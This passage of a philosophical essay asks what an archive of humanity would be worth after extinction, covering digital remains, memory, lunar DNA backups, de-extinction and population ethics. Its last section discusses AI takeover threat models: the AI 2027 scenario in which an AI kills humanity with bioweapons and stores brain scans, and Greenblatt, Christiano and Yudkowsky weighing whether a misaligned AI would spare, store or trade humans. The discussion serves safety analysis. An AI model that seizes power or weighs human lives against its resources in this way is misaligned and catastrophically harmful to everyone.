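If Pitcher is right, the archive fulfils the wishes of people who wanted to leave a record, but it does a small harm, for as long as it stands, to those who would have wanted their messages deleted. Most people's larger wishes were about other things, such as their children, their work or their language, and those wishes fail when everyone dies, including the wishes of people who were already dead. A woman who died in 1950 after giving her life to a village school loses what she worked for when there are no more children to teach. Pitcher's view therefore gives a further reason to regret the storage-only outcome, and the archive makes up for very little of that loss.

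### Treating data like a corpse

Öhman and Floridi's *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* is about companies that now keep dead people's profiles and sell chatbots that imitate them. They propose treating this data as an "informational corpse" and borrowing the rules that museums follow for human remains. Museums must treat remains with dignity, whether or not the dead person could ever know, and nobody may use them purely for profit. Öhman and Floridi want companies to tell customers how their data might appear after their death. They also say a company shouldn't let someone's chatbot become very different from the one they signed up for, or build one from a dead relative's data.

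An AI system that mined the vault for anything it could sell would break these rules. Deleting the vault with due ceremony would less clearly break them, since cremation can be a respectful way to treat a body. Comparing the archive to a body also limits how much the archive can be worth. People look after graves because of who is in them, and no one thinks a well-kept cemetery makes up for the deaths.

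Öhman's book goes further and, according to The Spectator, defines a person as the "narrative object" we refer to when we talk about someone in the third person, which extends beyond the self that produced it. His model for looking after the dead is Max Brod, who published the manuscripts that Franz Kafka had asked him to destroy. Pitcher's theory suggests that Brod harmed Kafka, even though readers gained. By Öhman's definition, Brod was looking after Kafka in this larger sense. A vault of letters and videos might hold a good deal of Marta in the same sense, but the definition depends on people talking about each other, and here nobody is left to talk about her.

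### Remembering takes people

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit opens *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) with an army officer who couldn't remember the name of a soldier who had died under his command. The army presumably had the name on file, so no information was lost, but people were outraged that the officer hadn't cared enough to remember it.

Margalit thinks that duties of memory belong mainly to what he calls thick relations, such as those within a family, a circle of friends or a nation. Humanity as a whole ought to remember only the worst crimes, such as slavery and mass extermination, because they attack the idea that we share a common humanity. Archives help a community share the work of remembering, and duties of memory are a good reason to record victims' names while there are people to read them. But storing names on a disc isn't the same as remembering people, and if everyone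 in the community has died, no one is left to have the duty.

He also recalls an argument between his parents after the Second World War. His mother thought that the Jews who remained should live as communities of memory, like candles lit for the dead. His father answered that they were people, not candles, and that it would be better to build a community that thought mostly about the future. They disagreed about how much of their lives the living should give to the dead, but neither proposed preserving memory without living people to do the remembering.

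### Moore's unseen world

The English philosopher G. E. Moore devised a test for value that doesn't depend on anyone. His teacher Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nothing seems good, on reflection, unless it relates to human existence, or at least to consciousness. Sidgwick thought nobody would find it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it.

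In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist, even if nobody ever had seen or could see either one.

The same test works for the archive if we compare two dead planets that nobody will ever visit. One has the vault, and the other has a vault with the same kind of discs, covered in random marks. If the first planet seems better, it can't be because it holds more information in the mathematical sense that engineers use. Random marks carry at least as much of that information as letters do, because none of them can be predicted from the rest.

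A third planet might have marks that, by chance, form the letters and brain scans of people who never lived. Many people who prefer the archive to random marks would also prefer it to these. If so, they value the archive's connection with real people. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its history, as with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An archive could be valuable for its own sake in this way, but that value would come from the people it describes.

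Those who agree with Sidgwick have a fair reply. You can't imagine an unseen world without, in a way, looking at it, so the preference for beauty may come from the pleasure of imagining it. It is also hard to imagine the archive without hoping that somebody will eventually find a way in, and that hope may be why it seems worth keeping.

Moore conceded most of Sidgwick's point. Later in *Principia Ethica*, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He thought the greatest goods by far were personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things, both of which require someone to experience them. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything could be good in itself without some feeling or awareness. If nothing can, an unread archive has no final value.

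### Would any of this make up for the people?

Floridi comes closest to giving a reason to say yes, because he thinks that people are, at one level of description, information. But he lists killing among the gravest ways of destroying information, and holds that no later good can redeem an act that was utterly wrong. So on his view the vault can't compensate for the deaths, however well somebody maintains it. His ranking is still awkward for human beings, because his highest class, responsible agents, includes "full-AI robots". A world that contained the vault and a capable AI to tend and extend it would therefore still have members of that class.

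For Pitcher and Feinberg, the archive is worth about as much as people's wishes to leave one. For Margalit, it is a tool that nobody is using, and Sidgwick would assign it no value. None of the four regards it as a replacement for the people it describes.

The living outcome includes the archive too, so valuing the archive for its own sake gives no reason to prefer the storage-only outcome to the living one. It is only a reason to prefer storage alone to total loss. Saving the archive could conflict with saving people only if someone had to choose between them, for example if a fire threatened both Marta and the only copy of her file.

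If Marta's file were worth one day of good life, which seems generous, the choice would be easy, since her 40 remaining years contain about 14,600 days. The choice is harder if the file gains value for as long as it exists, even if it gains only one second of good life per year. Forty years contain about 1.26 billion seconds, so after about 1.26 billion years the file would have been worth more than the rest of Marta's life, and the Southampton team expects its crystal to last for billions of years. Someone who added up value over time would have to leave her in the fire. To avoid that, anyone who thinks an unread archive has final value must count that value only once, cap it, or hold that no amount of it outweighs a life.

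## Would humanity survive if it could be rebuilt from an archive?

An archive would be worth far more if someone could grow people from it. Marta wouldn't be one of them, since a genome doesn't restore an individual, but there would be human beings again. Whether humanity would then have survived depends on what humanity is, and how much its survival matters depends on why extinction is bad.

### A message on the Moon

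In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) plan for a catastrophe that kills every human but leaves other animals alive. Another species might eventually become intelligent and explore the Moon. If it found human DNA there, with instructions for using it, it might decide to make humans.

The first step would be to add discs and DNA samples to landers that are going to the Moon anyway. A later mission would bury a larger store in a polar crater, and a lunar colony, if there ever is one, could dig deeper vaults.

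How long an archive would have to last depends on whether anyone survived the catastrophe. If a few people did, their descendants might rebuild a civilisation within about 10,000 years, and a bunker on Earth would last long enough to help them. If nobody did, intelligence would have to evolve again from a quite different line of animals, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect to take around 100 million years. Complex life on Earth may have 600 million years left, which is enough time for that to happen. But erosion and moving continents would by then have destroyed most of what we left on Earth, while the Moon's surface changes very slowly.

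Data could probably last 100 million years under a few metres of lunar soil, which would protect it from small meteorites. Tissue is harder to preserve. There are about 50 trillion minutes in 100 million years, so cold would have to slow a sample's chemistry 50 trillion times to keep it as fresh as it would be after one minute at body temperature. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, slows it 700 trillion times. Shackleton crater is slightly too warm, at about 90 kelvin, but Hermite crater, near the Moon's north pole, is at 26. Even at that temperature, the radioactive potassium that all tissue contains would still damage it. Turchin and Denkenberger have little hope that frozen embryos would still be viable, though even damaged ones might help someone work out how a human cell was put together.

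Somebody also has to find the store. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking it with a pattern of craters that points to the spot. An astronomer on Earth with a one-metre telescope could see the pattern only if the craters were about 500 metres across, and making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tons. Craters of five or ten metres would be much cheaper, but probably nobody would notice them before sending spacecraft, so the store would be found later. That delay matters because the message is also meant to warn its finders about whatever killed us. To capture what happened, a recorder on the Moon would save news from Earth until no more arrived.

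The full message would need at least 100 gigabytes. It would include lessons in a human language, DNA from hundreds of people to prevent inbreeding, and a record of how people bring up children. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that the finders would recreate us in return for the warning and the scientific data. They acknowledge that the finders could keep the data without recreating anyone. The finders might also hesitate to bring back a species that had destroyed itself.

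For the plan to work, all of the following have to happen:

1. The catastrophe kills all humans but not all life.
2. No later catastrophe of similar size follows.
3. Another civilisation evolves, or visitors arrive from elsewhere.
4. The message lasts until then.
5. Somebody finds it and can read it.
6. They know how to make human beings from it.
7. They want to.

If we assume, purely for illustration, that each of these has a one-half chance, the plan would work one time in 128. Turchin and Denkenberger call the chances of success from a single small payload "minuscule", because it would most likely be lost. The warning might do more good than the DNA because, as they also point out, Earth would already have a civilisation by then, and adding a few humans to it would probably be worth much less than having a civilisation at all.

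### Survivors and signals

Most of these conditions disappear if the archive is for people who are still alive. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, propose a data store for settlers on the Moon, which would work rather like an aircraft's black box. Lasers would send it updates from Earth, and at 622 megabits a second it could receive more than a petabyte a year. A NASA experiment reached that speed in 2013, but only from lunar orbit to Earth, and the link in the other direction was much slower. The settlers would know where the archive was and could repair it, so it wouldn't need a beacon or a disc that lasts for millions of years.

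In this plan, humanity never dies out. The archive helps the survivors recover a civilisation, and the survivors supply the wombs, the parents and the native speakers. But the settlement would have to support itself without Earth, and no such settlement exists yet.

The physicist Vahe Gurzadyan, in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, suggests sending genomes across space as radio signals. The Kolmogorov complexity of a message is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, so a million repetitions of one letter have a much lower complexity than a million random letters, which can't be shortened much. Genomes contain many repeats, which shorten the program, and species share many genes, so adding other species to a message that already contained the human genome would lengthen it relatively little. Gurzadyan puts the human genome's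 complexity below 100 billion bits, which is a generous limit, since the uncompressed sequence takes only 6.2 billion.

His formula for the minimum energy of a signal gives a surprisingly small figure. An antenna the size of the old Arecibo telescope would need at least 10 million joules, or about 3 kilowatt-hours, to send 100 billion bits over 10,000 parsecs, a good part of the way across the Galaxy. He imagines self-copying machines that would spread through the Galaxy in about 30 million years and receive such signals.

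Kolmogorov complexity is useful because it hardly depends on which computer runs the program. Switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that lets one computer simulate the other. But a genome "runs" in a living cell inside a mother. A receiver that had never seen a cell or a mother would also need a description of them, and nobody knows how long that would be.

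### What gene banks keep

Nobody has rebuilt human beings from storage, but conservation biologists have some experience with other species. The Frozen Zoo in San Diego has been freezing living cells since the 1970s and now holds cells from more than a thousand kinds of animal, along with sperm, eggs and embryos. Seed banks do the same for plants. In 2015, after the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they took their duplicate seeds out of the vault on Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back. That worked very well, but it needed farmland and people who knew how to grow the seeds.

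The Frozen Zoo also has cells from the po'ouli, a small Hawaiian bird. The last known po'ouli died in 2004, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists the species as extinct. The IUCN considers an animal species extinct once there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and frozen cells aren't individuals.

Unlike frozen cells, animals in a living population breed, compete, adapt to new diseases and learn from each other. Young male regent honeyeaters, an Australian songbird, learn their song from older males. So few older males remain that some young ones copy other species instead, and these males seem to have more trouble finding a mate. The genes are all still there, but part of the birds' behavior is disappearing.

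De-extinction, the attempt to bring back a lost species, has so far fallen short of its goal. In 2003, scientists cloned the last Pyrenean ibex, a female called Celia who had died three years earlier. The clone lived for only a few minutes because of a lung defect. Even a healthy clone would have had no male Pyrenean ibex to mate with.

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as dire wolves, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells. IUCN's specialists on wild dogs concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor ecological substitutes for them.

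In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret that had died in 1988, and in 2024 another of her clones had kits. But a domestic ferret carried the first clone, and the clones had potential mates because the species had never quite died out. A civilisation that found human DNA in 100 million years would have no apes to carry the pregnancy, although humans could have left it instructions.

Storage might also make the loss it is meant to protect against more likely. Lean (2025) discusses the worry, known as moral hazard, that people may do less to keep a species alive if they think it can be brought back. This could happen even if the technology doesn't work, as long as the right people or institutions believe it does. An archive on the Moon could have the same effect, although a one-in-128 chance shouldn't reassure anyone much.

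### Is a species a line of lives or a set of instructions?

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in "Duties to Endangered Species" (1985) that a species is a lineage that continues through individual organisms and is suited to the place where they live. He called extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it kills individuals and also ends the process that produces new ones. A zoo or a seed bank preserves some products of that process but doesn't continue it. If Rolston is right, humanity ends when the last person dies, and people grown later from stored genomes begin a new lineage that resembles ours.

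Others care more about the genetic information. In "The Noah's Ark Problem" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared each species to a library and its genes to the books. If a library burns down, we mainly lose the books that no other library has. By that standard, a gene bank that keeps copies of all of a species' genes has saved most of what mattered, and the cloned ferrets are a success because they carry gene variants that the living population had lost.

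A gap in time alone doesn't seem to end a line of descent. In 2005, scientists in Israel grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old, and it would be odd to say that the seed's line had ended and started again. People grown from frozen embryos could continue the human line in the same way, even on Rolston's view. This is harder to say of people whose DNA a machine has assembled from a text file, because no living thing connects them to us.

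Weitzman's comparison also leaves out a lot for humans, because so much of what people are like comes from other people. Turchin and Denkenberger even say that someone raised without human culture isn't truly human. But such a child would still be human in every way that should affect how anyone treats them. Even so, a population of such children might not be what people have in mind when they hope that humanity survives.

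### When would humanity be over?

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses examples to test what people mean by the word. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but science, art and complex language disappear. In another, only one man and one woman are left, and they can't rebuild the population. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and thinks it is over in both cases.

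Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom would also count intelligent successors of other kinds as humanity's survival. By Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity ends if only emulations remain, however well they are doing, because they don't have human bodies. A rebuilt population could meet her definition, which doesn't require an unbroken line of generations, if it was large and thriving and had learned enough from the records. A dozen people kept in a zoo by another species probably wouldn't meet it.

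Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the right definition of human survival depends on why we care about it. Someone who wants to conserve something valuable that already exists will look for people whose minds and bodies are like ours. Someone who cares about which values shape the future may accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange for good reasons. If a rebuilt population had familiar bodies but had learned all its values from the species that raised it, it might satisfy the first person and disappoint the second.

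### What the deaths of 8 billion people would cost

Suppose 8 billion people die on the same day, each with 40 good years ahead of them. A thousand years later, machines grow 8 billion new people from stored genomes. The new people are as happy as the old ones, and their population stays at 8 billion for the next million years. Without the catastrophe, the population would have been 8 billion throughout.

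On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has it. The catastrophe leaves a gap of 1,000 years in which 8 billion people would have been alive at any time, so 8 trillion years of good life are lost. The people who died would have lived 320 billion of those years, or 4%, and people who were never born would have lived the rest. But the million years after the gap contain 8,000 trillion years of good life, so rebuilding the population saves all but 0.1% of the total. In the storage-only and total loss outcomes, all of it is lost.

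This explains why someone who holds the total view might take seriously even a plan that would probably fail. A one-in-128 chance of that million-year future is worth about 62 trillion years of life on average, nearly 200 times what the dead lost. Preventing the catastrophe would still be better. If the gap lasted 100 million years, it would use up a sixth of the time that complex life has left on Earth.

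According to the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The catastrophe is worse for the 8 billion people who die, who together lose 320 billion years of life. They lose the same amount whether machines later grow new people, the archive lies unused, or nothing survives. The new people have good lives, but on the usual version of this view, never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. Creating them therefore doesn't improve the outcome, and all three outcomes are equally bad. Rebuilding is better only if being created can benefit someone, or if those who died wanted humanity to continue and fulfilling that wish is good for them.

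Both views judge extinction by what happens to individual lives. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues instead that humanity itself has final value and that the right response is to sustain it. He thinks the reason to keep humanity going isn't also a reason to make it bigger. If only the number of happy lives counted, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived at once and then died out, or lived one generation after another for millions of years.

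Finneron-Burns objects that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another one, but people die. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. Her comparison also applies to rebuilding humanity from an archive. If a forest burns down and someone sows its stored seeds a thousand years later, the same kind of forest will grow in the same place, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is the same forest.

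Frick imagines a case close to that of the rebuilt population, in which human generations follow one another without ever learning that earlier ones existed. He thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. If the machines used only the genomes, the new people would be in much the same position. If the new people also had the letters, the music and the history, and understood that these came from people like themselves, much more would survive. On Frick's view, a rebuilt population therefore seems better than storage alone, though how much better depends on the records the new people have. Storage alone might be slightly better than total loss because it keeps some of what humanity made, but it doesn't keep humanity going.

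### Projects that need a future

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Most people would be horrified, even though they wouldn't be there to see it. Scheffler concludes that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would start by adding up the happiness and suffering that the asteroid would prevent.

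Many activities would also seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher may expect a cure only long after her death, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly before the asteroid struck. Much the same is true of reforming an institution or protecting a river.

The asteroid would also kill the people you love, so the horror might be mainly about them. Scheffler therefore uses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile but nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people in the story lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Scheffler suspects we would react similarly, but this is a guess about psychology, and some people might find friendship, music or gardening enough.

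A promise to rebuild humanity could restore some of these reasons. If the cancer researcher's notes went into the archive, they could help patients a thousand years later, and a composer could hope for an audience. The promise would do less for a woman who wanted to pass on a farm or a language to her grandchildren, and it only helps people who know about it and believe it. If everyone dies without warning, nobody has time to become discouraged, and the remaining question is whether somebody later takes up their projects. Rebuilding humanity is better than storage alone because it makes that possible. On Scheffler's view that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, storage alone is still a little better than total loss, since an archive keeps some of the things people valued.

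The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its last generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour extinction. This makes the last item on Turchin and Denkenberger's list look harder, because the people with the strongest reasons to want humanity back would all be dead, and the finders of the archive would never have met any of us.

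The four views compare like this:

| View | What the catastrophe cost, if machines rebuild the population | Rebuilt population or storage only? | Storage only or total loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8 trillion years of good life, mostly those of people never born | Rebuilt, by a very long way | Equal if nobody reads the archive |
| Person-affecting view | 320 billion years, all belonging to the 8 billion who died | Equal | Equal |
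| Final value of humanity | An unbroken human history, and perhaps humanity itself | Rebuilt, especially if the new people have the records | Storage, slightly |
| Scheffler's view | The people and traditions that the dead cared about, and projects that couldn't wait | Rebuilt, if the new people can take up old projects | Storage, slightly |

### How people judge extinction

Derek Parfit proposed testing how much the future matters to someone by asking them to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the bigger difference was between the two wars, because humanity could recover from the first, but he expected most people to disagree.

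For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of this question, replacing the war with a catastrophe and 99% with 80%. They divided the participants into five groups. Most people in every group ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% as worst. The team asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The table shows the share who chose the second, along with the results of a repeat study with 855 Americans.

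| What participants had to consider | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to think about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

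Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims and think little about the future unless someone mentions it. The zebra and sterility results support this, because participants presumably worried less about immediate suffering in those cases, although the American sterility result could be due to chance. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% for the plain question and 77% for the happy future. In a small group of people devoted to preventing human extinction, it was 86% and 95%.

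Participants who read the happy-future version also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which the plain version didn't mention. Some of the increase might therefore come from sadness about losing knowledge and culture, rather than from the prospect of a happy future. Asking the question again with an archive that survives would help to separate the two effects.

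Researchers could also ask people about a catastrophe that kills everyone and is followed by a rebuilt population, because in the existing questions the outcome with the most deaths is always the one with no future. People who mainly care about the victims should judge the rebuilt outcome to be about as bad as permanent extinction, while those who mainly care about whether humanity has a future should place it much closer to the catastrophe that kills 80%.

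*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In its surveys, 69% and 66% of two American samples said so, as did 70% of a Chinese one. The reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. An archive could preserve some of the progress, and a rebuilt population would at least mean that there were future generations, but neither would lessen the pain of those who died.

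## If an AI took over and kept our brain scans, would it have killed us?

The archives described so far are ones that people make as a precaution. An AI system that took over the world might also make one, from people it was about to kill or had just killed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, has two endings. In one, an AI called Consensus-1 finds in 2030 that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few who survive. Robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". The scans and genomes, stored in a memory bank, are all that is left of the human era.

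If the AI stores the scans but nobody ever runs them, hardly anyone would deny that it killed us. If somebody does run them, people who write about AI takeover disagree about whether to call what happened death. They also disagree about whether an AI that cared enough to store people would leave them alive.

### Records for sale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more or less literally. But in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the book's online companion, they say they expect a superintelligence to kill us "but only mostly", since it might keep records of people for its own reasons.

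Yudkowsky and Soares then give the most plausible story they know in which humanity gets to keep living, though they don't consider its ending happy. An AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to collect the energy of every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens who have their own superintelligence to defend them. The aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run some of the people in it in a zoo, where those people can argue about whether everyone really died.

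If aliens bought the scans and revived us, that would be a delayed revival, and the delay could be very long. *AI 2027* supposes that there are no aliens within about 50 million light-years, so even at the speed of light a sale might be tens of millions of years away. The revived people would also depend completely on their buyers, and a bad enough life in an alien zoo would leave them worse off than if nobody had kept the scans.

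Yudkowsky and Soares also answer people who hope an AI would find us too interesting to kill. Chess programs win without anything like a human player's dedication, and an AI might likewise learn about the world without feeling curious about it. If it did have something like curiosity, it could probably build minds it found more interesting than ours. An AI that wanted to preserve its own history could keep our brains "in amber", or a file describing how our atoms used to be arranged.

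This seems right about history. Someone who wants to know what happened in 2026 needs evidence from 2026, and living people are poor evidence because they forget and change. A record is less useful for learning what people would do in a new situation, because someone has to be there to respond. But an AI could run emulations for that and stop them when the experiment was over. Neither kind of curiosity would give it a reason to let people live their own lives.

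### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He describes his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs, which act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. If that happens, he guesses that about 50% of people now alive would die, on average across the ways it could go, and that human extinction is about 25% likely.

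In his view, people could die because killing them helps the AIs to win or keep power, or because the AIs actively want them dead. They could also die because the AIs expand their industry until Earth is unlivable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, and don't care enough to protect anyone. Industrial expansion contributes the most, with a 15% chance of extinction and about 30% of people dead in expectation. An active wish to kill contributes perhaps a 4% chance of extinction. If industry doesn't finish everyone off, the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so, and kills about a quarter of people on average. Greenblatt adds these up to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share is

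0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

These numbers depend on an unusual definition of death. Greenblatt counts people uploaded by an AI as dead unless they consent to it or would accept it on reflection. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. Extinction means that the takeover leaves everyone dead in this sense within 300 years.

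The definition doesn't mention scans that nobody runs. In the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter pointed out that an AI could keep its uploads paused until it had a reason to start them, which would be effectively the same as death. Greenblatt agreed that uploads nobody ever unpauses count as death, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because it would take so few resources. So he and Yudkowsky could both say that Consensus-1 killed everyone, at least if the scans stay in the memory bank.

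### Is storing people much cheaper than keeping them alive?

An AI that cares only slightly about people will presumably do only what is cheap, so a good deal depends on the relative costs. Greenblatt guesses at them as shares of all the resources the AIs will ever be able to reach:

| What the AIs keep | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage to its environment | Less than a billionth |
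| Physical humans, perhaps in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than keeping Earth, and probably well under a billionth |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth, or possibly less |

Keeping people physically alive would hinder the AI mainly by delaying its industrial expansion. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach.

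A rough calculation shows how small the loss is. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so each year the reachable volume falls by about

3 ÷ 16 billion ≈ 1 part in 5 billion.

A month's delay would lose about 1 part in 64 billion of the galaxies within reach. This is still a lot in absolute terms. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a year's delay loses about four of them.

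One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was surprised that Greenblatt saw so little difference between keeping people alive for many generations and putting them "on ice", to be turned back on only if somebody wanted to buy them. The second option seemed to take far fewer resources. If so, an AI that was slightly kind, or that hoped to trade, would probably store people rather than keep them alive.

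Greenblatt replied that the main burden on the AI is the same whether it scans people before they die or moves them into shelters, because it has to round them up first either way. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding. After that, he thinks, even giving people a whole star would be a negligible loss to the AI compared with the delay.

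Storing information about people would probably take far less material than keeping them alive. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter that he hopes a future AI will read, allows ten tons of space habitat per person, or around 100 billion tons for everybody. He thinks information about people could fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material, which could store exabytes. That's too little for complete brain scans, since even bare lists of the connections in 8 billion brains, at 450 terabytes per brain, would take 3.6 million exabytes. But at one exabyte per milligram, those lists would weigh only 3.6 kilograms, nearly 30 trillion times less than the habitats.

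Greenblatt is probably right that materials matter less than time to a patient AI that can mine other planets, since Turchin's habitats would use less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. It is less clear that storing people's scans would delay the AI as much as keeping them alive. Consensus-1 scans people after killing them, so it doesn't have to persuade them to cooperate or keep them alive until they are scanned. Greenblatt says that not killing people during the takeover puts the AI at the same disadvantage whether it uploads them or keeps them alive. That holds only if the AI has to scan them while they are alive. If it can scan the newly dead, it could carry out even the most violent kind of takeover and still store people's scans, but it couldn't do so and keep them alive.

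### Caring a little

The argument that an AI would need few resources to spare people is older than Greenblatt's notes. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for energy, or to stop them from building a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance closer to 50% than 99%.

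Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If so, even a tiny preference about what happens to people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought the likelier reasons for mass death were wars between AIs, weak AIs that couldn't win without killing, and AIs with a specific goal that people got in the way of, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

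Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight can reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault doesn't give $77.18 to everyone who asks, even though he could easily afford it.

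A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person spends their whole fruit budget on peaches instead of putting 1% of it into apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it and still give up the people for one more galaxy every time it had the choice.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would set aside a billionth of its resources for people however much it had. He thinks humans often care about others like this. He says even people who mostly try to do the most good they can probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a poor fit for AIs that developers train by rewarding success. Neither has direct evidence about an AI that could take over.

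The objection also applies to archives. An AI that put every kilogram to its best use wouldn't keep 3.6 kilograms of brain data out of slight fondness, any more than it would keep the people. It would keep the data only if it had no more valuable use for the material, for example because it expected to find a buyer. So if the commenter is right about how AIs care, an AI wouldn't spare anyone out of kindness, and its remaining reasons would mostly be reasons to keep data.

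Even an AI that set something aside might not use it for us. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. He compares this to people who preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes adds that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 breeds human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", that sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything.

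### What would a buyer want?

Greenblatt puts more weight on trade than on kindness. In a later comment, he estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them an incentive to do so, provided that the AIs care about such deals and nobody offers even more for something else. The trade could be with aliens they meet, or it could be "acausal", meaning that two parties who never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict that the other will do the same.

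A commenter on Redwood Research's notes was far less hopeful, and saw only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, whether for its own reasons or because of trade. For trade to help, aliens would have to be not only kind but so bothered by the loss of humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

The customers might also want different things. The commenter who raised storage in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes imagines some who would pay for living people with a star system of their own. Others might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to people who had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might only be curious. When the AI has to decide, it doesn't know who is out there or what they will offer. Storing everyone lets it sell to nearly all of them, because it can rebuild people and even the solar system later. It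 loses only those who insist on an original that was never interrupted.

Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that typical humans consider about as bad as death. He had in mind buyers who don't want anyone to do such things to people against their wishes. Such a buyer is paying for how the AI treats people now, and a scan made after killing them wouldn't prove good treatment. The commenter wasn't convinced that aliens would respect our wishes so closely, and suspected that they might care about our choices roughly as much as we care about a tree's. This disagreement is hard to settle, but unless buyers of Greenblatt's kind outbid the rest, the argument from trade doesn't support the outcome in which people stay alive.

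### Reasons to keep people, and what they need

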